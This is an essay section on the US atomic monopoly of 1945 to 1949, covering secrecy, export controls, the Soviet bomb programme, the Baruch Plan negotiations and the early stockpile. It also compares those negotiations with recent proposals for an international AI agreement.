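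In August 1945, after Hiroshima, the American government itself released an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, usually called the Smyth Report. Smyth left out how the plutonium bomb worked, but he described the methods that had succeeded, including the graphite reactors at Hanford, so a Soviet reader could learn which approaches were worth pursuing.

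A year later Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August. It created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission decided to release. This information was therefore secret from the start, whether or not an official had stamped it. Anyone who passed it on to help a foreign country faced up to twenty years in prison. If the offender had meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it, the court could impose death or life imprisonment. The Act also required exporters of uranium to have a licence and the FBI to investigate everyone the Commission hired.

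Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum on cooperation in November 1945, and that December officials started drafting an agreement to replace the wartime one. But the Act made no exception for allies, and it ended most of this cooperation. It barred any exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working, and Wikipedia's *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a "substantial rift" with Britain as a result. Britain had also given the Americans its share of the Trust's wartime ore, which left it with no reserve. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Congress allowed some sharing again in October 1951, and the two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958.

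Cutting off Britain did little to slow the Soviet Union, which already had the most important secret. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, fourteen months before Truman signed the Act. The law came too late to keep the design from Fuchs, though its supporters could fairly point out that he had come through Britain.

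### Export controls and a plan for sabotage

Two accounts published by the CIA must be wrong to say that CoCom, the Coordinating Committee through which Western countries restricted sales to the Communist world, was controlling exports in April 1946. Lowenhaupt recalls that American officials put vacuum pumps on the "COCOM" list that month and so stopped an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York. Steury writes that CoCom imposed comprehensive restrictions from that date. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), CoCom's members agreed on its framework in November 1949 and it began work on 1 January 1950, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

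Lowenhaupt may still be right about the pumps. Congress had given the president power to control exports of militarily useful goods in 1940, and some of those powers were still in force. But any American controls in 1946 were much patchier than Steury suggests. According to the State Department's *Memorandum Prepared in the Department of Commerce*, from 1948, the rule that every shipment to the Soviet Union needed its own licence took effect on 1 March of that year. Even then, the Commerce Department could not stop other countries from reselling American goods, and it had no definite control over unclassified technical data. Britain and other countries also had trade agreements with Moscow that covered goods the Americans wanted to withhold.

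Soviet buyers used the gaps in the controls. A group working at Amtorg from December 1946 bought about three million dollars' worth of goods that seemed to be for the atomic programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. In 1947 one of them tried to buy the leak detectors used in American uranium-235 plants. The American army in Germany did stop sending vacuum pumps and special steel to the Soviet zone that year, after learning that the calcium works at Bitterfeld was short of both. Lowenhaupt calls the effect of the controls on the Soviet programme "problematical", but he is sure they pushed Soviet-bloc factories to make a wider range of goods.

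In the spring of 1948 British and American intelligence officers considered a more direct measure, Operation Spanner, which would slip boron into the Bitterfeld calcium to spoil the Soviet uranium. Ordinary boron might have shown up in a routine chemical test, because only a fifth of it is boron-10, the form that absorbs neutrons best. The Manhattan Project had once made a product that was nearly 90 per cent boron-10, so a much smaller dose of that would work. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to lend some, on condition that nobody admitted it if any was lost. Then Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the British agent there refused to add the larger amount that would survive distillation in the Soviet Union. After Joe-1 the boron was returned to storage. The plan was probably too late anyway, since the first Soviet plutonium reactor started up in June 1948, when the British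 and Americans were still exchanging calcium samples.

### The Soviet programme

Igor Kurchatov had run a small atomic project since 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, a decree of the Soviet war cabinet made it a national priority under Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief. Boris Vannikov, who had managed wartime munitions production, ran the new administration that built the industry. American analysts later tried to reconstruct this decision from the orders reaching Bitterfeld. They concluded that the Soviets had "no coordinated plan of action" in August 1945 and made the decision around January 1946.

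The Soviets' first problem was a shortage of uranium ore. Their geologists found promising deposits in Kazakhstan and Tajikistan, but in places so remote that building roads and housing would take years. Most of the early ore therefore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In 1946 British intelligence learned that a ten-ton freight car was leaving the old Czech mines at Jáchymov for Riehl's plant every ten days. The Soviets had also seized German stocks. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, later recalled Kurchatov telling him that the hundred or so tons of uranium oxide they had found in Germany had saved a year. By 1948, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the mines were producing enough for an industrial programme.

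Kurchatov also needed purer graphite and uranium metal than Soviet industry had ever produced in quantity. He had enough of both by Christmas Day 1946, when his first reactor, F-1, started up in Moscow. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes it as apparently based on an American test reactor at Hanford. F-1 initially ran at ten watts, far too little to make plutonium for a bomb, but it let the physicists check their calculations and test materials for a bigger reactor.

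The bigger reactor, a 100-megawatt graphite design in the southern Urals known as Plant A, started up in June 1948. Fuel elements soon swelled and stuck in their channels, and the aluminium tubes around them corroded. Early in 1949 the operators had to shut the reactor down for about two months to unload the fuel and replace the tubes. Uranium was too scarce to throw away, so workers salvaged the fuel by hand and received heavy doses of radiation. By the summer they had enough plutonium for one bomb.

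The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. David Holloway reports in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994) that Kurchatov and Khariton based its design on Fuchs's description. When Russian historians tried to publish that description in 1992, the atomic ministry stopped them on the grounds that it might help other countries build a bomb. Beria's programme gave the copy priority over original designs, so the second Soviet bomb, which used the designers' own ideas, was not tested until September 1951. It yielded 38 kilotons, well above the first.

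### What shortened the road

The Soviet Union took almost exactly four years from the decree to the test. The Americans had taken about three and a half, without another country's secrets to help them. The help the Soviets received must therefore have roughly made up for their ruined economy and shortage of ore.

Historians have argued most about espionage. Fuchs was the main source on the design, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a separate account to check his against. A Russian participant, in an account in the online archive Libmonster, put the time saved at "only a year at the most" and added that Fuchs himself thought he had only helped them avoid wrong turnings. Western estimates are usually one to two years. The Russian physicists had an obvious reason to play down the spies' contribution, and retired intelligence officers have had a reason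 to play it up. The two years between the copied bomb and the first of the Soviets' own design fit the higher figure, but this is weak evidence because the designers had less reason to hurry after 1949 and had learned from the first bomb.

The stolen design could save time only if the Soviets would otherwise have had enough plutonium for a bomb before they had a design. They had very little plutonium before 1949, so they could not have built a bomb from a finished design in 1947. Information about reactors may have mattered as much, since the reactors took up most of the four years. Holloway notes that an early biographer credited Kurchatov with remarkable scientific intuition, and that Kurchatov's own reports, released much later, show how much of this came from reading about the American work. The Smyth Report made part of the same information public. Nobody seems to have estimated how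 much time the information saved, though the German mistake over graphite suggests that a single correct fact could save a great deal.

The German specialists probably contributed less than their reputations suggest. The Soviets recruited well over a hundred technicians and a few distinguished scientists, including Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate. But Hertz's group worked on separating uranium-235 and Max Vollmer's on heavy water, and the first bomb used neither. Nikolaus Riehl's group did make uranium metal, which the reactors needed, and after the test the government made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour.

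Knowing that a bomb was possible also helped. Steury calls the advantage "incalculable", which is fair, because it affected the politics as well as the physics. Before Hiroshima, Kurchatov was asking for resources to attempt something that might fail. Afterwards, Stalin could order whole industries built, and he supervised them constantly, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a US Air Force Academy paper. The secret police ran many of the sites, and one of the generals in charge, Avraamy Zavenyagin, had built the nickel works at Norilsk, in the far north of Siberia. Gordin adds that Stalin could strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe for the chemical industry the project needed.

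Groves's September 1945 estimate suggests how much time this effort saved. He allowed two to five years less for the industrial work under a major effort than at a peacetime pace. That is more time than anyone quoted here claims the spies saved.

### Did denial buy time?

The dates of the two programmes show roughly where the Soviets fell behind. The American count below starts on 17 June 1942, when the army took over the work.

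| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale start to first reactor | 5½ months | 16 months |
| First reactor to first large plutonium reactor | 22 months | 17½ months |
| Plutonium reactor to first test | 9½ months | 14½ months |
| Total | 37 months | 48 months |

The Soviets fell behind mainly at the beginning, while Kurchatov was collecting uranium and graphite. They then built their plutonium reactor faster than the Americans had, but lost time again when it broke down. If a shortage of uranium caused the whole delay in the first stage, and the Trust caused the whole shortage, then the Trust delayed the Soviets by between ten and eleven months.

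Both assumptions tend to overstate how much the Trust delayed the Soviets. Purifying the graphite also took time, in a country that had just lost much of its industry, and Belgium might well have refused to sell Congo ore to Stalin even without the Trust. On the other hand, the Soviets knew so much that, with plenty of ore, they might have beaten the American pace by a wider margin in the later stages. Still, a delay of a few months to a year seems a reasonable guess, and it's hard to find support for a much longer one. Secrecy after 1945 and the export controls probably added little to that delay. The controls became general only three months before Plant A started.

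A uranium shortage was in any case a poor way to prevent a first bomb. In his letter to Patterson, Groves had put the practical minimum for an atomic project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium. American analysts thought the Soviets had more than four times that amount of uranium oxide by June 1947. They later assumed that each ton of uranium in a Soviet reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, which at that rate would take only 15 to 30 tons of uranium to produce. A large reactor needs more uranium than that to run at all, but Lowenhaupt's figures imply a first load of about 100 tons for a reactor bigger than Plant A. Once the Soviets had filled a reactor, scarce ore could not delay their first bomb by much, though it could limit how many they built and may have kept their stockpile small for longer.

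Groves knew the weaknesses of his monopoly but left them out of his public forecasts. Four days after he gave the Senate his estimate of 15 to 20 years, he signed the letter conceding that the Soviets had low-grade ore and could use it if they ignored the cost. The Trust doesn't fully explain his long forecasts, since he had other reasons for them, including his low opinion of Soviet industry.

The evidence against the CIA's analysts is stronger, because they wrote their reasoning down. Steury found that in a March 1948 report they relied heavily on the assumption that the export controls were working, and judged that a lack of equipment had brought Soviet atomic plants close to their limit. Their belief in the ore shortage had also led them to discount espionage. As late as July 1950, four months after a British court had convicted Fuchs, the CIA still did not believe that spying had helped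 the Soviet programme at all. To check whether denial was working, the agency needed to know how much uranium the Soviets had, but it estimated this from the same geological surveys that had made denial look promising. The Trust probably delayed the Soviet bomb by less than a year, but belief in its effectiveness helped persuade the CIA to allow for three years of delays.

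## Offering the lead in exchange for international control

Some of the people most closely involved with the bomb proposed giving up the American lead in return for an agreement on international control, while other countries still had a reason to make concessions for one.

### From Bohr to the Moscow conference

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed trading the lead for international control before anyone had an atomic bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it, but neither took up the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe note that in his memorandum to Roosevelt, Bohr asked for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security", but did not explain how control would work.

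That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant gave Stimson a more practical version. They thought other countries could catch up within four years. That was eleven months too short, a much smaller error than the CIA's in 1948. They also doubted that the United States could monopolise uranium. So they proposed sharing the science with every country, keeping the manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections.

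Stimson took another year to reach the bargain that Chace thinks Truman should have offered. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to tell the Soviets nothing about the bomb without a "real quid pro quo", such as freer government at home. By June 1945 he would also have accepted international control or a settlement in Eastern Europe in return. In July he went back to demanding liberalisation first. By September he had concluded that Stalin would never make such concessions, and he proposed the bargain without them, as a "covenant" of mutual promises. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that his approaching retirement made this easier, since he could leave a legacy at little risk to himself.

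In November Bush drew up a three-stage plan for Byrnes. The United Nations would first spread basic science, then set up inspections while countries gradually exchanged information about their mines and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage. By then Byrnes had found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, and he took a version of the plan to Moscow in December. His officials had changed it so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

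The Moscow conference produced the United Nations commission, but Byrnes lost support in the process. He had left some powerful, sceptical congressmen out of the policymaking, and they worked against him. Britain and especially France resented his bargaining directly with the Soviets.

### An authority that owns the mines

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Acheson to study what the United States should propose. The committee, which included Groves, gave the detailed work to five consultants: Oppenheimer; David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency; and three executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. They worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. Their report, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, is the most detailed American plan of the period.

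In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered inspection, as most people did, and decided that it could not work by itself. If countries promised not to build bombs but could still mine uranium and run reactors for electricity, inspectors would have to establish what the owners intended to do with the product, because the work that leads to a power station is mostly the same as the work that leads to a bomb. A single gas diffusion plant for separating uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would also have to know as much as the operators, or they might not recognise a new method. Barnard and his colleagues doubted that scientists of that quality would want a career in auditing, and expected every inspection to imply an accusation of bad faith.

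Barnard and colleagues proposed taking the dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Any government that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. They called such a mine a "red light". A government would give the same sort of signal by building a plutonium reactor or interfering with one of the Authority's plants.

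This was practical only because few activities were dangerous. Both routes to a bomb start from uranium, so a country without any cannot get started. The Authority's monopoly would cover the supply of raw materials, the production of plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and the making of weapons. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power stations. The power stations would burn "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be very hard to turn into a bomb. (Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing does not really work, so the Authority would have needed to keep more of the industry for itself.)

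A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one country did this, the others would have some on their territory too. Baruch later estimated that a country that seized a plant could have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. So the plan would have given every country a similar starting point and let the others see when a race began, but it would not have made atomic war impossible.

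The plan's main practical weakness was that a violation could serve as a warning only if someone detected it. The consultants thought that existing knowledge of uranium deposits made secret mining manageable. But American intelligence analysts relied on the same sort of knowledge and had no direct evidence of the mines already working in the Urals. The Authority's geologists would have had to search the Soviet Union themselves, and early. Barnard and colleagues accordingly called control of raw materials "the first job" the Authority had to do.

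The consultants left most of the remaining timetable to negotiators. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, or on any particular date. It estimated that sharing the information needed to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped rival a year on a five-year programme. If the plan collapsed halfway through, the consultants wrote, the United States would still be in "a favorable position", because its plants would still be on American soil. This reassured Americans but could give a Soviet reader a reason to refuse.

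### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Truman put Baruch in charge of the American proposal in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and the idea of the danger signal, but it left more room for private industry in mining and refining and made punishment central.

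Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to operating a dangerous plant without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says this automatic punishment went much further than the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He also wanted to suspend the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members, though only on atomic matters, insisting that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

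Baruch changed the order of stages less than his critics suggest. The consultants had already put the survey of raw materials first in their plan, but they had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch specified that the country would stop production and dispose of its bombs only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

Baruch's demand about the veto was probably worth very little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace all made much the same objection. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop the other powers from fighting one. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which made it hard for him to give way.

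Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two United Nations committees, both under the Security Council and subject to its veto, would work out how to exchange information and ensure compliance. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that Gromyko argued in August that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

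| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| Main sign of a violation | Any national mine or plant | Any unlicensed dangerous activity | Left for a committee to work out |
| Punishment | Left largely open | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | National law, and Security Council action subject to the veto |
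| End of American bomb production | Left to negotiation | Once control and penalties are working | When the treaty takes effect |

Gromyko's plan was at least as one-sided as Baruch's. The United States would have had to destroy its whole arsenal within three months, with no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that Moscow proposed the plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme, without expecting Washington to accept it.

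The commission approved the main points of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A document from the Eisenhower Library, reproduced by ICAAD, dates the vote to 30 December 1946. Other accounts give 31 December, the day the commission's chairman sent its report to the UN Security Council. The margin made no difference, since the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

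### Who goes first?

The problem of stages, or which side would give up its advantages first, was harder than the dispute over vetoes, and Wallace described it better than any of the negotiators did. He said the Soviets held "two cards", the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, while the Americans had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and a chain of bases. In his view, Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

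Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Washington could have withdrawn after the survey, having given up very little and gained a map of Soviet mines and plants at a time when American planners were struggling to find targets. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would prepare the way for a preventive attack, and some Americans were calling for one.

Reversing the order would have shifted the risk to the United States. If it had disarmed first, the Soviet Union could have kept its secrets and finished its bomb. The two governments also could not trade equal amounts at each step, because they held different kinds of assets. A country that kept its factories could replace a dismantled bomb, but a country that revealed the location of its mines could not take that information back. The Americans had a similar worry about sharing their technical knowledge.

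Halting American bomb production might have narrowed the gap. The Americans would have given up something real while the geologists worked, and they could have resumed production if the talks failed. Acheson's committee had left this option open by refusing to say when production should stop. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, attacked Baruch's plan for letting the United States go on making bombs during most of the transition.

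Even a fairer sequence would have run into the deeper problem of inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side often exposes the other to attack. This trade-off was especially bad for uranium, because to rule out a secret mine, inspectors had to be able to go almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, a police state that let in hardly any foreigners.

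### Was there an agreement to miss?

The best argument that the United States missed an agreement is that it made its offer too late. In September 1945 the wartime alliance had not quite broken down, and Stimson wanted to approach Stalin directly instead of in front of the whole United Nations. By the time Baruch spoke, the public had learned of a Soviet atomic spy ring and Soviet troops had overstayed a deadline for leaving Iran. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, had also sent Washington his "Long Telegram" arguing against cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. An offer made nine months earlier might still have failed, but the people making it would have wanted it accepted.

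The terms could have been better too. If Wallace was right, the United States would have given up almost nothing by dropping its demand about the veto, and a halt in production would have met *Pravda*'s objection. Baruch's team made little effort to find such compromises, because they considered his plan the most the country could safely offer and preferred no deal to a weaker one.

There are also signs that the Soviet position was shifting that autumn. David Holloway describes them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces a set of cables from Stalin's personal papers. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and Beria that the Soviets' "passive defense" made them look opposed to any verification. Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary.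 On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved within two days.

The cables look less hopeful on a closer reading. According to Holloway's summary, Skobeltsyn complained that the Soviet position looked weak. Molotov proposed inspection because the Americans were attacking his plan for lacking it, and the bodies he proposed would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Holloway thinks that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing agreement possible or desirable. They wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from the monopoly, and a coherent alternative served that purpose. Their instructions had hardly changed two years later, when a draft directive of November 1948 rejected production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

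Stalin had also made his decision before any of these offers reached him. He ordered the crash programme in August 1945, some weeks before the cabinet discussed Stimson's covenant, under which he would have had to stop it. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not seem to fear an arms race, thought he could catch up, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on having his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but the first claim is consistent with what Stalin was doing at the time.

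Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the talks. A better negotiator would still have had to deal with Stalin, and if Stalin had been more flexible, the problem of stages and a sceptical Congress would have remained. They think the talks needed a radically different situation to succeed, such as rough military parity between the two countries, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor. They admit that historians know less about the Soviet side than the American one, but the Soviet evidence that has come out mostly supports their view.

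Chace's claim that the direct approach might have worked has two further problems. Byrnes did bargain directly with the Soviets in December 1945, although he proposed Bush's staged plan rather than Stimson's simpler exchange. And Stimson's exchange consisted of promises, so Stalin could have signed it, accepted help with peaceful reactors, and kept working on a bomb in secret. American intelligence, which misdated the first Soviet reactor by at least six months, would have had little chance of catching him. So an agreement may have been possible in 1945, but probably not one that stopped the Soviet bomb.

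Truman can still be faulted for not finding out whether Stalin would have accepted international control. Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the bomb, so approaching him privately in September 1945 would have revealed little, though it might have annoyed London and Congress. The approach would probably have failed, but Washington would then have learned early that it had only a few years to prepare.

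### What the long forecasts did to the offer

Americans also had less interest in a deal because they expected the monopoly to last. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's confidence in early 1946 directly to Groves, who could win arguments about the length of the lead by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the secret evidence. Baruch and his associates thought that if the talks failed, the United States would remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades. Most officials looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected to keep the lead for that long.

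The longer a country expects its lead to last, the more it thinks it would give up by agreeing to a treaty. When Baruch spoke, the first Soviet test was three years and two months away. Someone who knew this would have seen that a treaty meant giving up about three years of American monopoly for a chance of avoiding an arms race with no obvious end. To someone who believed in a twenty-year lead, the same treaty meant giving up twenty years of monopoly, and the arms race was a problem for another generation.

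The Acheson-Lilienthal report warned that the monopoly could not last. But it described the differences of opinion about how long it would last as "valid" and said only that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. A reader who trusted Groves could accept that range and see no reason to hurry.

Meanwhile Stalin expected to close the gap. Each government therefore thought it could do better by waiting, the Americans because they expected to stay ahead and the Soviets because they expected to have their own bomb soon. They could not both be right, but as long as both believed it, neither had much reason to agree to terms acceptable to the other. A better American forecast would have removed the American reason to wait. But it would not have changed Stalin's mind, and it might have pushed some Americans towards force instead of a treaty.

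### Draft treaties for AI

The Baruch Plan has come up again in writing about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, cites Zaidi and Dafoe's study alongside proposals for an international AI laboratory, which would somewhat resemble the Atomic Development Authority. The most detailed recent draft agreement is modeled on later treaties, mainly those on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons, but its drafters still had to answer most of the questions that divided Baruch and Gromyko.

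*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, fewer than some leading models of 2025 had used. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Under the agreement, smaller training runs, down to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building.

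Scher and colleagues' proposal would control chips much as the 1946 plan would have controlled uranium. An undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for, just as an unlicensed mine would have been. Their definitions also include the "red light", by presuming that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and over the limits is trying to build superintelligence.

But owners would keep their chips, and the coalition's technical body would mostly track, inspect and test. Barnard and colleagues had warned against such an agency because inspectors who do no research of their own fall behind the people they inspect. The new draft addresses this by restricting AI research. Its drafters estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so without such restrictions inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.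 It is doubtful that governments could police ideas as well as chips, and the drafters say they are "not excited" about trying.

The proposal formally keeps the veto, as Gromyko wanted, so the United States and China could each block the coalition's decisions. However, a country with credible evidence of a violation could sabotage or even bomb a data centre without asking first, and the coalition's council would review the action afterwards. This is close to Wallace's point that a veto cannot stop countries from responding to a broken treaty. It also revives a Soviet fear of 1946, because a government that declares its data centres to inspectors also gives its rivals a list of targets.

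The problem of stages looks easier now than it was in 1946. The United States and China both already have large data centres and advanced models, so they can reveal similar things at the same time and stop training together. The leader would also give up a shorter lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They acknowledge that the United States would still lose its lead under the agreement they propose, and that neither government was worried enough to sign it.

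*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast Baruch's failure with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. They think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and they doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would look like. Their argument fits Zaidi and Dafoe's view that parity would have helped in 1946. But the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members agreed not to acquire any, so it is weak evidence that two leading rivals would agree to stop.

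The case for acting immediately also needs more work. Scher and colleagues start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues "far less fully" that a treaty is the best remedy, and that one should be enacted now, than that the danger is real. In 1946 many people accepted the danger, but the talks failed over the remedy.

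Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their agreement in steps. The presidents would begin with a joint declaration, then open secure channels between officials, and later exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems. By late 2026 the two governments had taken a few steps of this kind. In September, according to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported the following month that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. The next step in the draft would require each country to tell the other the location and computing capacity of its data centres, which would again raise the question of who goes first.

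## Turning the lead into military force and political pressure

When the United Nations talks stalled at the end of 1946, the United States still had the bomb and could try to benefit from it by arming or by making threats. Both depended on how many bombs its aircraft could drop. Few people in Washington knew this number, which was tiny for most of the monopoly.

### How many bombs there were

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Many accounts use a higher series instead, which Gartner gives in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. (A kiloton is the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

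| Year | Bombs, official count | Built that year | Total power in kilotons | Bombs, higher series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9,530 | 369 |

The two counts may differ because they were taken at different times of year. Alternating between them from 1948 gives 50, 110, 170, 235, 299 and 369 bombs, a steady rise of 60 to 70 every six months. This pattern would fit if the official count was taken in the middle of each year and the other at the end. This is a guess, but if it is right, the United States had roughly 190 bombs on the day of Joe-1.

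A third figure is lower than either. When the Atomic Energy Commission took stock in early 1947 of what it had inherited from Groves, the stockpile probably held unassembled parts for about seven bombs. The figures differ partly because they depend on what counts as a bomb. Technicians stored the parts separately because the batteries in an assembled bomb ran down within days. Each bomb also needed a small polonium neutron source, and polonium loses half its strength in about 20 weeks. A list of weapons built could therefore be longer than a list of working sets. Seven is still two fewer than the official count for 1946, and the Department of Energy warns that its numbers rest on the records available and may change. These figures suggest that in early 1947 the country had somewhere between seven and thirteen sets of parts and no bomb ready to load.

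### Why there were so few

Plutonium was the first bottleneck. All of it came from three reactors at Hanford, and by 1946 radiation was making their graphite swell. The operators shut one reactor down and ran the other two at reduced power to make them last. Uranium-235 was less scarce, but the Hiroshima bomb used it so wastefully that nobody wanted to build many more like it.

The second bottleneck was assembly. The standard bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and a team of 39 specialists needed more than two days to put it together. Many of those who had learned to do this during the war had gone home. The third bottleneck was aircraft, because a B-29 could carry the bomb only after mechanics altered its bomb bay. In 1948 the air force still had only about 30 of these modified aircraft, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico.

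In April and May 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission tested three bombs at Eniwetok, in the Marshall Islands, in Operation Sandstone. Wellerstein (2025), a historian of nuclear weapons, describes them as the first tests of new designs since Trinity. One idea was the "levitated" core, which leaves a gap between the core and the shell around it so that the shell picks up speed before it strikes the core. Another was the composite core, which combines uranium-235 with plutonium so that each bomb needs less plutonium. One of the new designs released nearly twice the energy of the Trinity bomb. The Commission could now make more bombs, and more powerful ones, from the same material.

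Much of this benefit came late. If the official count was taken in mid-year, the jump from 13 bombs to 50 was almost over before anyone had the results of Sandstone. The average yield of a bomb in the stockpile was 20 kilotons in 1947, 25 in 1949 and 32 in 1950. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the United States retired 135 bombs and built 264, which suggests that it was replacing old designs with new ones on a large scale.

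### What the planners wanted to do with them

Military planners asked for large numbers of bombs from the start. In September 1945, less than two weeks after the formal Japanese surrender, Major General Lauris Norstad of the army air forces sent Groves an estimate that the country needed at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. His staff had allowed about three bombs for each Soviet city, then roughly doubled the total because they expected only 48 per cent of the bombs to work as intended. Groves called the number excessive, pointing out that Hiroshima no longer existed as a city although the bomb had totally destroyed only part of it.

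The first joint plan, in 1946, was nearly as ambitious. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the planners wanted 196 bombs for 20 Soviet cities when only nine bombs existed. They had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed it was large. They expected to lose up to 35 per cent of the attacking bombers.

Planners relied on the bomb because they had little else. In another plan of 1946, called PINCHER, they counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites, against 17 for the Western allies. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1947-1949* (Condit, 1996), an official history, describes a later plan, HALFMOON, which the service chiefs approved in May 1948. Western troops in Germany would fall back to the Rhine and then to French and Italian ports, where ships would evacuate them. By the fifteenth day, bombers would start attacking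 the Soviet Union from Britain, the Suez area and Okinawa.

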